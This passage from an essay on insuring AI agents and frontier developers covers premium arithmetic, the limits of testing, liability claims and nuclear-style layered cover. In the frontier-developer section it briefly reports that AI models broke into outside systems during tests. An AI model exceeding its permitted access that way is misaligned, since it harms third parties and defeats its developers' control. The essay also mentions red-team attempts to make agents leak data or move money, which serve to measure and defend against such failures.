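At these rates, the agent has 200 serious failures a year, two of which become claims, so the expected loss is $80,000. The factors of 0.8 and 1.25 happen to cancel out. The accumulation loading raises the figure to $104,000, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of about $115,600, or just under six cents per conversation.

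Two claims a year is an average. If claims arise independently, the bank has a 14 percent chance of making none and a 5 percent chance of making five or more, which would cost the insurer at least $200,000. The insurer has to hold capital for such years, and its investors expect a return on that capital. The insurer also has to pay brokers, underwriters and claims staff. The formula has no separate term for expenses or the cost of capital, although the accumulation loading and the profit margin might cover part of both.

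The omission makes a large difference to the price. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. The bank's insurer expects to pay out $80,000 of its $115,600 premium, or 69 percent. To reach the usual range, it would have to charge between $133,000 and $200,000.

The formula also has no term for the policy's limit, so the severity figure has to be the insurer's share of each claim, not the whole cost. Suppose 99 out of 100 claims cost $10,000 each and the last one costs $3.01 million. The average is $40,000, as in the table. A limit of $1 million per claim affects only the largest claim, but it lowers the insurer's average cost to $19,900, which roughly halves the expected loss.

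### Charging by use

Trout and colleagues consider revenue and headcount, the usual measures of exposure, too crude for AI, because a firm that occasionally summarises documents with a model could have the same revenue as one that runs many agents for its customers. They would prefer to measure usage directly, for example by the number of requests sent to the model or the volume of text it processes, much as motor insurers record how far a lorry has driven. AIUC's business partners report that usage tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production. If the bank's agent handled 8 million conversations in the year instead of 2 million, the expected loss would be $320,000, even if the bank's revenue stayed the same.

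The best unit of exposure depends on what produces the claims. An insurer could count conversations for an agent that gives advice and payments for one that moves money. Text volume is the easiest to meter, but it can mislead because models that reason at length before answering may use many times more text for a slightly better answer. A bank that switched to such a model would look riskier on this measure even if it served no more customers.

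A fixed price per conversation would also be wrong if AI were becoming more reliable. To test whether it is, AIUC built two indices for 2023 to 2025, which Trout and colleagues report. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over frontier or generative AI, and two sets of disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about content they removed or reported and accounts they banned. The usage index averages users of Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. AIUC scaled each series to its 2023 value where one existed.

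By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80 percent. AIUC then recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and the ratio fell clearly in 44 cases. In the other case, the only incident data left came from the companies' own disclosures, which had little data for 2023.

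This result is less solid than it sounds, because most of the series may share a bias. Dropping series one at a time shows that no single one drives the trend, but it can't rule out a shared bias. News coverage and lawsuits may both miss a growing share of failures as AI becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that, in the incident database, underreporting heavily outweighs the opposite effect of greater public attention. The index also combines harm that happened with misuse that a company stopped, and it has only three annual data points. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. Even that figure is hard to interpret, since better detection produces more moderation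 actions.

The index gives the bank's insurer a reason to review the price per conversation often, but not to cut it by 80 percent. It counts incidents without accounting for how much each one costs, and Trout and colleagues believe that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. Their examples range from Air Canada's refund to a lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, blames false AI-generated search results from Google for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. If claims per conversation fell by 80 percent but the average claim became five times as costly, the expected loss per conversation would stay the same.

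### Points for safeguards

The factor of 0.8 for system specification gives the bank a discount for features that should make its agent safer. Discounts of this size are common in other kinds of insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers take up to 25 percent off for excellent security. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues would give a larger discount for a defence that blocks hidden instructions by design than for a filter that tries to recognise them, because a creative attacker can get past the filter.

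Trout and colleagues suggest setting such discounts consistently with a points system like the one US property insurers use for fire. The Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which dates back to a 1915 grading schedule, scores each community from 0 to 105.5 on how well its emergency communications, fire department and water supply meet published standards. Property insurers charge less in communities with better scores. A companion schedule collects more than 1,200 data points on how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. An AI agent could earn points for up-to-date safeguards, good monitoring, its stress test results, and how the company manages it.

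A points system would let small insurers price safeguards without employing their own AI engineers. It would also tell policyholders in advance which improvements would lower their premium. But someone has to decide how many points each safeguard deserves. Fire insurers can check their schedule against a century of fires, while nobody has yet compared AI safeguards with claims on that scale. Nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. The US pool, American Nuclear Insurers, inspects each plant and gives it an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that researchers, with hardly any accidents to check the rating against, found that it agreed with the regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index. An AI score could be checked the same way, although the experts behind the different assessments could all be making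 the same mistake.

An insurer that uses both test results and a points system must also avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If the testers left the bank's filters on, the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 already reflects the filters, and a further 20 percent discount for them makes the premium too low. The discount should go to features the test couldn't pick up, such as a human check before any payment leaves the bank, which stops a failure from becoming a claim. The sector factor can cause the same problem. If the $40,000 average came from claims against banks, multiplying by 1.25 because the policyholder is a bank charges it twice for the same risk.

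### What 3,000 clean tests can show

The premium in the worked example assumed a known failure rate. In practice, an underwriter has only a limited number of test results, and a result with no failures is often the hardest to price. Suppose testers put the bank's agent through 3,000 realistic conversations and it never fails.

When an agent passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after 3,000 clean tests, an underwriter can say with 95 percent confidence only that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is ten times the rate in the worked example. It would mean 2,000 failures a year, 20 claims and an expected loss of $800,000, for which the formula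 gives a premium of nearly $1.16 million.

A best estimate of the failure rate would be lower than the bound. An agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass all 3,000 tests 74 percent of the time, one that fails once in 2,000 would do so 22 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 only 5 percent of the time. The clean result is therefore stronger evidence for the lower failure rates, but it doesn't rule out the higher ones. An underwriter could choose a rate in between by assuming that the next test would fail, which gives a rate of about 1 in 3,000 and an expected loss of $267,000.

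Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (1981), discussed the same shortcut for reactors. After 500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, people often took 1 in 500 per reactor-year as the highest plausible rate. Wood pointed out that even at a rate of 1 in 300, there was a 19 percent chance of no catastrophe in 500 reactor-years.

Choosing among these figures is partly a commercial decision. Charging every bank for the worst failure rate its tests allow would drive away the safer ones, while using the most likely rate would undercharge some of the riskier ones. More testing narrows the gap, but showing that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 conversations takes 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630.

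The arithmetic also requires each test to be drawn independently and at random from the conversations the agent will have. If the testers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 30 times, they have 3,000 results but may have learned little more than they would from 100 separate tests.

### Adding claims to the estimate

Once the policy has run for a year, the insurer has some claims to go on as well. Actuaries combine an earlier estimate with new experience by credibility weighting:

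New estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate, where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the amount of experience, measured in conversations, and k is the amount at which experience counts as much as the earlier estimate.

Suppose k is 4 million conversations. After a year with 2 million conversations, Z is one third, so the new estimate gives one third of the weight to the year's claims and two thirds to the test results. Based on the tests, the insurer expected one claim per million conversations. If the bank made five claims, or 2.5 per million, the new estimate is 1.5 per million, and the expected loss for the next year rises from $80,000 to $120,000. If it made no claims, the estimate falls to 0.67 per million and the expected loss to about $53,000.

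The value of k depends on how well test scores predict claims. It should be large if banks with the same score have very similar claim rates, because a difference in one year's claims is then probably luck, and small if their claim rates vary widely. A k of 4 million in this example implies that the true claim rates of banks with the same score typically differ from their average by about half. An insurer can calculate k from the records of many policyholders, but insurers have to guess it for AI policies because there have been so few claims so far.

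AI also makes n hard to accumulate. If the bank's supplier replaces the model halfway through the year, the first million conversations are weak evidence about the new model. If the insurer counts only the second million, Z drops to one fifth. Claims also arrive late, because a lawsuit may take years to settle. By the time an insurer has enough experience to rely on, much of it may concern an agent that is no longer in use.

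Insurers entering a new market often sell small policies without much modelling, then use the claims to work out what to charge. Some even undercharge at first to gather data faster, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* This can work for cover against an AI model's wrong answers about bank fees, where claims are small and an insurer can correct its prices at the next renewal. Insurers can't price catastrophe cover this way, because the first claim could ruin them.

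Trout and colleagues think insurers should rely on tests because claims data goes out of date quickly. A performance evaluation describes the agent the bank is running now, with its own safeguards and instructions, while an industry table describes the average of many older systems. That is a good reason to give tests a lot of weight, provided they predict claims.

### How far test scores carry over to real use

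Writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, the consultant Joerg Proeve describes the chain an underwriter needs: a measurable signal has to correlate with how often losses happen, then with how much they cost, and insurers have to be able to model the result across many policies. Proeve has not seen anyone demonstrate this chain in public, and quotes a June 2026 report in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

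That conclusion fits general benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, better than it fits tests built for one agent. Trout and colleagues already advise against using benchmarks to price a particular deployment, but they don't show that the tests they prefer predict claims either.

A high benchmark score can hide how inconsistently a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a paper from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. The same five models averaged only 85.8 percent when the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct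 answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Which column matters to an insurer depends on the policy. If each conversation is a separate chance of a claim, expected loss depends on the single-try rate, and the underwriter should look at failures instead of successes. Opus 5.5 failed four times as often as Astra, though their success rates of 91.2 and 97.8 percent look fairly close. The second column is a better guide when one job has many steps and any mistake spoils it, as when an agent processes a mortgage application.

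The results also indicate whether a model fails repeatably or erratically. Kelly and colleagues asked Astra each question four times. It got all four answers wrong on about 2 percent of questions and gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 0.4 percent. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model always got wrong and half from erratic answers. A bank's testers can find a repeatable failure with one good question, but if they miss it, every customer who asks that question gets the same wrong answer. Erratic failures take many repetitions to find, and the resulting claims are more likely to be scattered.

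None of these percentages belongs in the bank's premium. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong, so the exam is much harder for AI than ordinary customer service. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. The models also had no tools and answered in a single turn. The exam counts a refusal as a failure, and Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of the time. A refusal would annoy a customer but seldom lead to a lawsuit.

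Two details of the exam bear on how insurers should test. One is the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers fell from 97.5 percent at high effort to 55.1 percent at low effort. A bank that passed its evaluation at high effort and then switched to a lower setting to save money would be running a much less reliable agent under the same model name.

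The other is the accuracy of the marking. An AI model graded the answers, and a later check by a second model found that about 0.3 percent of all answers might have been wrongly marked as failures. That is accurate enough for comparing models on this exam. But it is 30 times the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 used in the bank's premium, so a grader with the same error rate would report far more false failures than real ones. The underwriter would need people to check every reported failure and a sample of the passes.

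Insurers could directly test the unproven link between test scores and claims. They could rank 100 agents like the bank's by test score and follow them for a year, which should produce about 200 claims. If the worse-scoring half had twice the claim rate of the better half, it would account for about 133 claims and the better half for about 67, a difference far too large to be chance. Armilla has already used more than 500 evaluations in its underwriting, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, so at least one insurer has many of the scores. The study would also need settled claims and a common definition of failure, and the insurers would have to share their findings.

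### How many failures become claims

Testing the agent cannot establish the figure of 1 claim per 100 failures, which affects the premium as much as the failure rate does. The bank's expected loss is $8,000 if only 1 failure in 1,000 becomes a claim, and $400,000 if 1 in 20 does.

A failure becomes a claim only if the customer notices it, loses enough to care and pursues the bank. Many failures go unnoticed because, as Trout and colleagues point out, an agent that goes wrong often keeps producing plausible answers instead of crashing. In other cases, customers notice the failure but lose too little to pursue it. Jake Moffatt went to a tribunal over CAD 812, but many passengers would have given up.

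This share can change while the agent stays the same. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140 percent from 2024. Part of the increase must reflect greater use of AI, but other customers and their lawyers also learn from successful cases that suing is worthwhile. If an agent gives thousands of people the same wrong answer, they could also join in one large suit when none of them would have sued alone. The insurer would then face few claims but a very high cost for each, so it shouldn't estimate the number of claims and their cost separately.

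An insurer could base its first estimate on complaints about the bank's human staff. Banks know roughly how many complaints their call centres receive and how many end in a payment, and a customer who loses money through bad advice has much the same complaint whether a person or an AI agent gave it. The insurer could then ask the bank to sample the agent's conversations, find the serious failures and record what happened to each customer. After a year, it would have measured what share of the serious failures at that bank led to claims, though the slowest claims would not yet have arrived.

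### Losses too rare to test

Suppose again that one claim in a hundred costs $3.01 million. With two claims a year, the bank would have such a claim about once in 50 years. In most years the insurer would pay around $20,000 and might conclude that it was overcharging.

Red teaming helps a little because testers can find out how bad a failure could get by trying to make the agent leak data or send unauthorised payments. If skilled testers can't make it move money at all, the insurer has some reason to expect fewer very large losses. But a successful test attack doesn't show how often anyone will attack a real bank that way, or what a court will award.

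For some risks, even the average loss is hard to define. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of nuclear accidents, fitted their costs to a Pareto distribution, in which very large losses are rare but can dominate the average. If losses ten times as large are at least a tenth as common, each tenfold increase in size adds at least as much to the average as the one before, so the average is infinite. This was true of the fitted model unless the researchers capped the size of the largest possible accident. They also found that accidents had become less frequent since the 1970s, but the losses remained just as heavy-tailed. AI incidents could likewise become less frequent per conversation while the worst ones remain as severe.

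Insurers priced cover for nuclear accidents with almost no claims to guide them. Wood describes how Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, worked backwards in 1973 from their premiums to the accident rate they implied. For cover between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year per million dollars. Denenberg set aside 42 percent of that for expenses, leaving $580 for losses, which implies an accident of that size about once in 1,700 reactor-years. The premium for the first million dollars of cover was $32,500, which, after the same deduction, implies an accident once in 53 reactor-years.

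The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a first test of these figures. It led to $25 million in damage claims after about 500 reactor-years of operation. Premiums had implied that an accident of that size would happen once in 1,060 reactor-years, while the US government's Reactor Safety Study had implied once in 33,000. One accident can't establish a rate, but Wood calculated that if the government's figure were right, there was only a 1.5 percent chance of such an accident happening so soon.

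The best-known figure is the rate of serious damage to a reactor's core. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (1981), Chernick, Fairley and colleagues estimated accident rates from existing insurance programmes and other sources. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that their study implied a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, compared with 1 in 20,000 in the government's study. It also cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that found the insurers closer to the truth. Trout and colleagues treat this as evidence that insurers can price a catastrophic risk with very little data.

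*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. By that count, the insurers' rate was 5 to 12 times too high and the government's was 4 to 10 times too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the insurers, because they were pricing the reactors of the 1970s and safety improved after Three Mile Island. They also never stated a rate, and part of the premium may have paid them for taking on a frightening risk. If so, they believed accidents were rarer than the calculation implies.

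The government's estimate came out too low because it left out some of the ways an accident could happen. The Reactor Safety Study listed the events that could start an accident and followed each one through to its consequences. It in effect treated any sequence the engineers failed to list as impossible, so omissions could only lower the total. Tests for an AI agent have the same flaw. If nobody thinks to test whether the bank's agent can be talked into changing another customer's address, the premium will include nothing for that failure.

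Insurers have repeatedly lost money on risks they had not recognised. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from cases like these that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they recognise it, even when their estimates are rough.

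The nuclear premiums also provide no information about the largest accidents, because insurers refused to cover more than $95 million. Wood could not tell whether insurers thought bigger accidents were likely, or thought them very unlikely but had no way to spread such a large loss.

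## Insuring the frontier developers

An insurer of frontier developers has only a handful of possible customers, so it can't rely on averaging losses across many policies. The nuclear insurers who limited their cover to $95 million could at least spread their risk over dozens of reactors.

Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 small businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, it expects 100 a year and will get between 80 and 120 in about 95 percent of years. A second insurer covers five developers, also with a 1 percent chance each, so it expects a claim about once in 20 years. If each claim reaches a policy limit of $1 billion, expected claims are $50 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion on hand to pay even one. If investors want an extra 10 percent a year for leaving that $1 billion at risk, they add $100 million to the annual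 premiums. The developers would then pay three times their expected losses, before the insurer's expenses.

Much more cover is available in better-understood lines of insurance. CSIS notes that a single large company can buy several billion dollars of property cover, while the largest publicly known cover for frontier developers is in the low hundreds of millions.

### The claims developers face

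| Claim | Sum | Could a policy cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' suit against Anthropic over pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement | Careless infringement, yes; knowing infringement, probably not |
| Suits against OpenAI over suicides | Undecided | Yes, if the injury counts as an accident |
| State attorneys general against OpenAI | Undecided | Legal defence, often; penalties, often not |
| Wolf River Electric against Google | $110 million claimed | Yes, as defamation, unless the policy excludes AI |
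| AI agents that reached outside systems during tests | One victim asked for $100 million in computing | Yes, if the developer neither intended nor expected it |

Liability insurance pays for accidents and carelessness but excludes harm that the policyholder intended or knew would happen. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts. Coverage therefore depends heavily on what people at the developer knew.

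The exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing is hard to apply to Anthropic's copyright settlement. The company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books and to destroy the files, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025). A judge had ruled that training on books could be fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. An insurer could argue that the exclusion applies because someone at Anthropic chose to download those copies. But many professional liability policies apply it only after a court makes a final finding of deliberate wrongdoing, and a settlement ends the case before that point. The insurer and the policyholder then have to negotiate how much the insurer owes.

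The suits over deaths look more like claims for ordinary accidents, because no developer wants a user to die. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, and S&P Global reports several suits alleging that the chatbot encouraged users to take their own lives. But Meta's experience suggests that cover for such claims is uncertain. CSIS reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, even though the plaintiffs had pleaded negligent design. An AI developer's insurers could likewise argue that the company deliberately built a chatbot to keep people talking, and that an injury from a product working as designed is not an accident.

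*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A policy might pay OpenAI's lawyers, but insurers commonly exclude fines and penalties, and some states forbid insuring them because that would weaken the punishment.

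Wolf River's suit fits existing insurance best, because general liability policies have long covered defamation. ISO's narrower exclusion, CG 40 48, would remove that cover. The exclusion would affect a frontier developer more than an airline, because it would apply to nearly everything the developer sells but only to the airline's chatbot.

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models, like Anthropic's, had broken into outside systems during tests. One of OpenAI's victims, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by the time of CSIS's survey. An exclusion for intentional acts depends on the policyholder's intent, and an AI model isn't the policyholder. If an agent breaks into a system on purpose and nobody at the developer foresaw it, the loss is still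 an accident for insurance purposes. That argument gets weaker with each incident, because a developer that ran the same kind of test in 2027, with the same gap in its network settings, would struggle to convince an insurer that it hadn't expected trouble.

Developers also agree to cover infringement claims against their customers, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's securities filing discloses uncapped indemnities. If one model infringes, Anthropic could therefore have to cover every customer sued over it. The filing also mentions a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission and the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company. Abrams (2025), head of claims at a specialty insurer, said the copyright settlement might lead to such suits.

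### What cover developers hold

The Financial Times reported the $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover in an October 2025 article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. One of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the cover, said of the industry, "we don't yet have enough capacity for [model] providers."

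OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and forming a captive, an insurance company it would own, according to Asianet Newsable. CSIS reports interest in a captive at Anthropic too. CSIS also writes that Anthropic agreed to pay its settlement from its balance sheet, but Semafor, summarising the Financial Times, says only some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Sellers's later account also implies that insurance paid part of the settlement, so the $1.5 billion loss was probably at least partly insured.

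Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that warns of catastrophes too large to insure, followed on October 26. It also warns that Anthropic's current policy may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" from an AI incident, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Insurers might also lack the expertise to cover such harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Lawyers list almost anything that could go wrong in these warnings to protect a company from shareholder suits. The warnings are therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, though they are fairly good evidence that Anthropic has less cover than it would want if one happened.

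The filing also shows how much loss Anthropic could absorb without insurance. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A $300 million policy like OpenAI's would equal about 0.2 percent of the money on hand, and the whole copyright settlement comes to just over 1 percent. Much of that money is already committed, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's agreements to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. But the company could pay for another settlement of the same size, so a policy that covers only the first few hundred million dollars does little for its solvency.

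Developers most need cover for losses of tens of billions of dollars or more. Victims need it just as much, because they can't collect the damages a court awards them from a company whose liabilities exceed its assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the warning in Anthropic's S-1 filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though no insurer could compensate anyone for an existential loss.

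### Splitting a very large loss into layers

Insurers usually divide a large risk into layers. The first layer covers losses from the first dollar up to a fixed amount, and the next covers losses above that. Trout and colleagues think that ordinary insurance could provide limits in the billions by 2030, but that the worst risks will need other institutions, such as a mutual owned by developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. In their outline, which CSIS relays, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, and an industry pool would cover losses above that, up to the low tens of billions.

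The table applies that outline to two losses. The split of the first $500 million, the exact size of the pool and the bond are invented. The larger loss is the $100 billion catastrophe that Trout and colleagues use as an example.

| Layer | Who pays | Slice | Of a $1.5 billion loss | Of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained loss or captive | The developer | First $100 million | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
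| Commercial cover | Insurers and reinsurers | Next $400 million | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Developers' mutual | All its members | Next $20 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Next $500 million | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers | The rest | Nothing | $79 billion |

A captive pays claims from the group's own money, so it does little to shift the loss. If a developer puts $100 million into a captive and then loses $100 million, the group as a whole is as badly off as it would be with no policy. Captives still let a company set money aside on insurance terms and buy reinsurance directly, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. An audit at this layer is useful to the board, which has to decide how much money to hold back and may have heard only an optimistic account of the risk.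 It is less useful to the developer's engineers, who could find out most of the same information themselves.

Commercial cover needs outside insurers. If each will risk at most $25 million on one developer, a $400 million layer needs at least 16 of them. They can't all send their own experts to examine the model, so one audit that every insurer trusts would save duplicated work. The most useful findings at this layer are whether the log of past incidents is complete and whether the controls on testing and on model weights work as described. These findings also establish what the developer knew before a loss, so an insurer could use them to refuse a claim as well as to price the cover.

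### How the nuclear industry did it

Every proposal for the higher layers borrows from US nuclear insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance modeled on nuclear insurance. The US nuclear system developed in several parts over more than twenty years.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities would not build reactors without insurance. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, contrary to CSIS's claim that they would not insure reactors at any price the utilities could pay. But a government study that year had put the worst possible property damage at $7 billion. The Act required operators of large reactors to buy all the private cover available, added $500 million of government indemnity, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two, $560 million.

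In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. For each reactor, the owner had to promise to pay up to $5 million after a serious accident at any reactor, even one it didn't own. By 1982 the scheme included 80 reactors, and their owners had promised $400 million. Private insurance added $160 million, bringing the total to $560 million, and the government indemnity ended.

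The amounts have since grown. American Nuclear Insurers, the private pool, now covers the first $500 million. If the damage is greater, the owners of about 95 reactors owe up to roughly $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. Together, the pool and the owners cover a little over $16 billion. In a $10 billion accident, the pool would pay $500 million and the owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or about $100 million per reactor. Insurers call the owners' payments retrospective premiums because they are due only after a loss, so the owners don't have to set the money aside in advance. No accident has ever triggered these payments, since the pool's coverage was enough for the claims from Three Mile Island.

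CSIS describes the federal government as the backstop to both layers. For commercial reactors this is now only loosely true. The law caps liability at the layers' combined total and commits Congress to consider further compensation, which is much weaker than an insurance policy. In return for the cap, the law makes it easier for victims to claim. The operator's insurance covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's manufacturer, and after a serious release of radiation the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that rules of this kind, which direct claims to one party without a dispute over fault, are also the best suited to insuring frontier AI.

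Price-Anderson pays for harm to other people, but the owner of Three Mile Island also faced a clean-up that cost about $1 billion, and it had only $300 million of property insurance. In 1980 the utilities formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL first covered the cost of replacement electricity while a damaged reactor stood idle, and later added property damage and decontamination. It can bill its members for more money if claims exceed its funds.

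The utilities had already set up a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident. INPO inspects and grades every plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the chief executives of all the member companies, so a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of the others. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and charges higher premiums for worse grades.

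This didn't always work quickly. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Pressure from other utilities was more effective once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

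### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is the number of members. If $9.5 billion were split among five developers instead of 95 reactors, each would owe $1.9 billion. Each would owe $4 billion to fund the $20 billion pool in the table. Anthropic could come up with that amount today, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt, and the others would then have to cover its share.

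The developers would also have to pay at a bad time. A catastrophe caused by one developer's model could lead governments to restrict all of them, or scare away their investors, just when the pool needed their money. Nuclear operators face some of this risk too. After the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012.

Most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies in 1979, so a utility in Georgia could teach one in Ohio to run a safer control room without hurting its own business. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and some of the techniques that make a model safe are close to those that make it good. Developers would therefore be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their training methods. Exchanging commercial details could also raise problems under competition law.

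CSIS's own objection is that a reactor stands in a known place, while an AI model runs inside thousands of businesses at once, with no shared regulator. One federal agency licenses the reactor, and everyone can recognise an accident there as a single event. A defect in an AI model could cause many small losses over several months, and the parties would have to agree whether these were one event before they knew which layer should pay. Some AI catastrophes would begin with a criminal misusing a model. A fund for accidents wouldn't necessarily pay for those, so the developers would have to agree in advance how to treat misuse.

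These differences argue more strongly against copying the 1957 Act than against layering itself. Retrospective premiums remain attractive for AI because developers could promise billions without taking the money out of research. But somebody would have to check that developers could still pay after a disaster.

### A mutual for developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine risks, and ban pure captives, which insure only their owner. The requirement should encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Without competitors, that insurer wouldn't have to cut prices or inspections to win business, and it could afford experts that an ordinary insurer could not. According to the article, developers are unlikely to form such an insurer without outside pressure.

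NEIL is the usual precedent for a developers' mutual, but only a partial one, because it mostly pays for its members' own damaged plants and lost electricity. A developers' mutual would mostly pay third parties, whose claims in the nuclear industry are covered by American Nuclear Insurers and the retrospective premiums. Liability claims take longer to settle than claims for members' own losses, and their size is harder to predict, so the mutual might not know for years how much to bill its members.

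Members of a mutual would have a strong interest in each other's conduct. If five developers shared losses equally, a careful one would pay $4 billion towards a $20 billion loss caused by a careless one. It would want the careless developer to pay a higher premium or leave. But if a risky developer left, the people it harmed would lose the mutual's protection, which is an argument for making membership compulsory.

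Audits could add most at this layer. INPO's inspectors came from other utilities, but AI developers would be unlikely to accept inspectors from their rivals. Independent auditors could instead examine each member under a nondisclosure agreement and give the mutual's staff a grade and the reasons for it, without passing one company's methods to another. They would have to examine the whole company, and in the same depth for every member, since a developer could reasonably refuse to pay more because its auditor had looked harder. An AAL-1 audit would be too shallow because the auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, so a member with something to hide could shift its losses to the others.

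The mutual could then divide premiums among its members by risk score, even without a loss probability, though the total would still be a guess. Suppose it needs $500 million a year and gives three members a score of 1 and two members a score of 2. The scores add up to 7, so the lower-risk members pay about $71 million each and the higher-risk members about $143 million each. Auditors would only have to judge which members are riskier and roughly by how much, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

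### Catastrophe bonds

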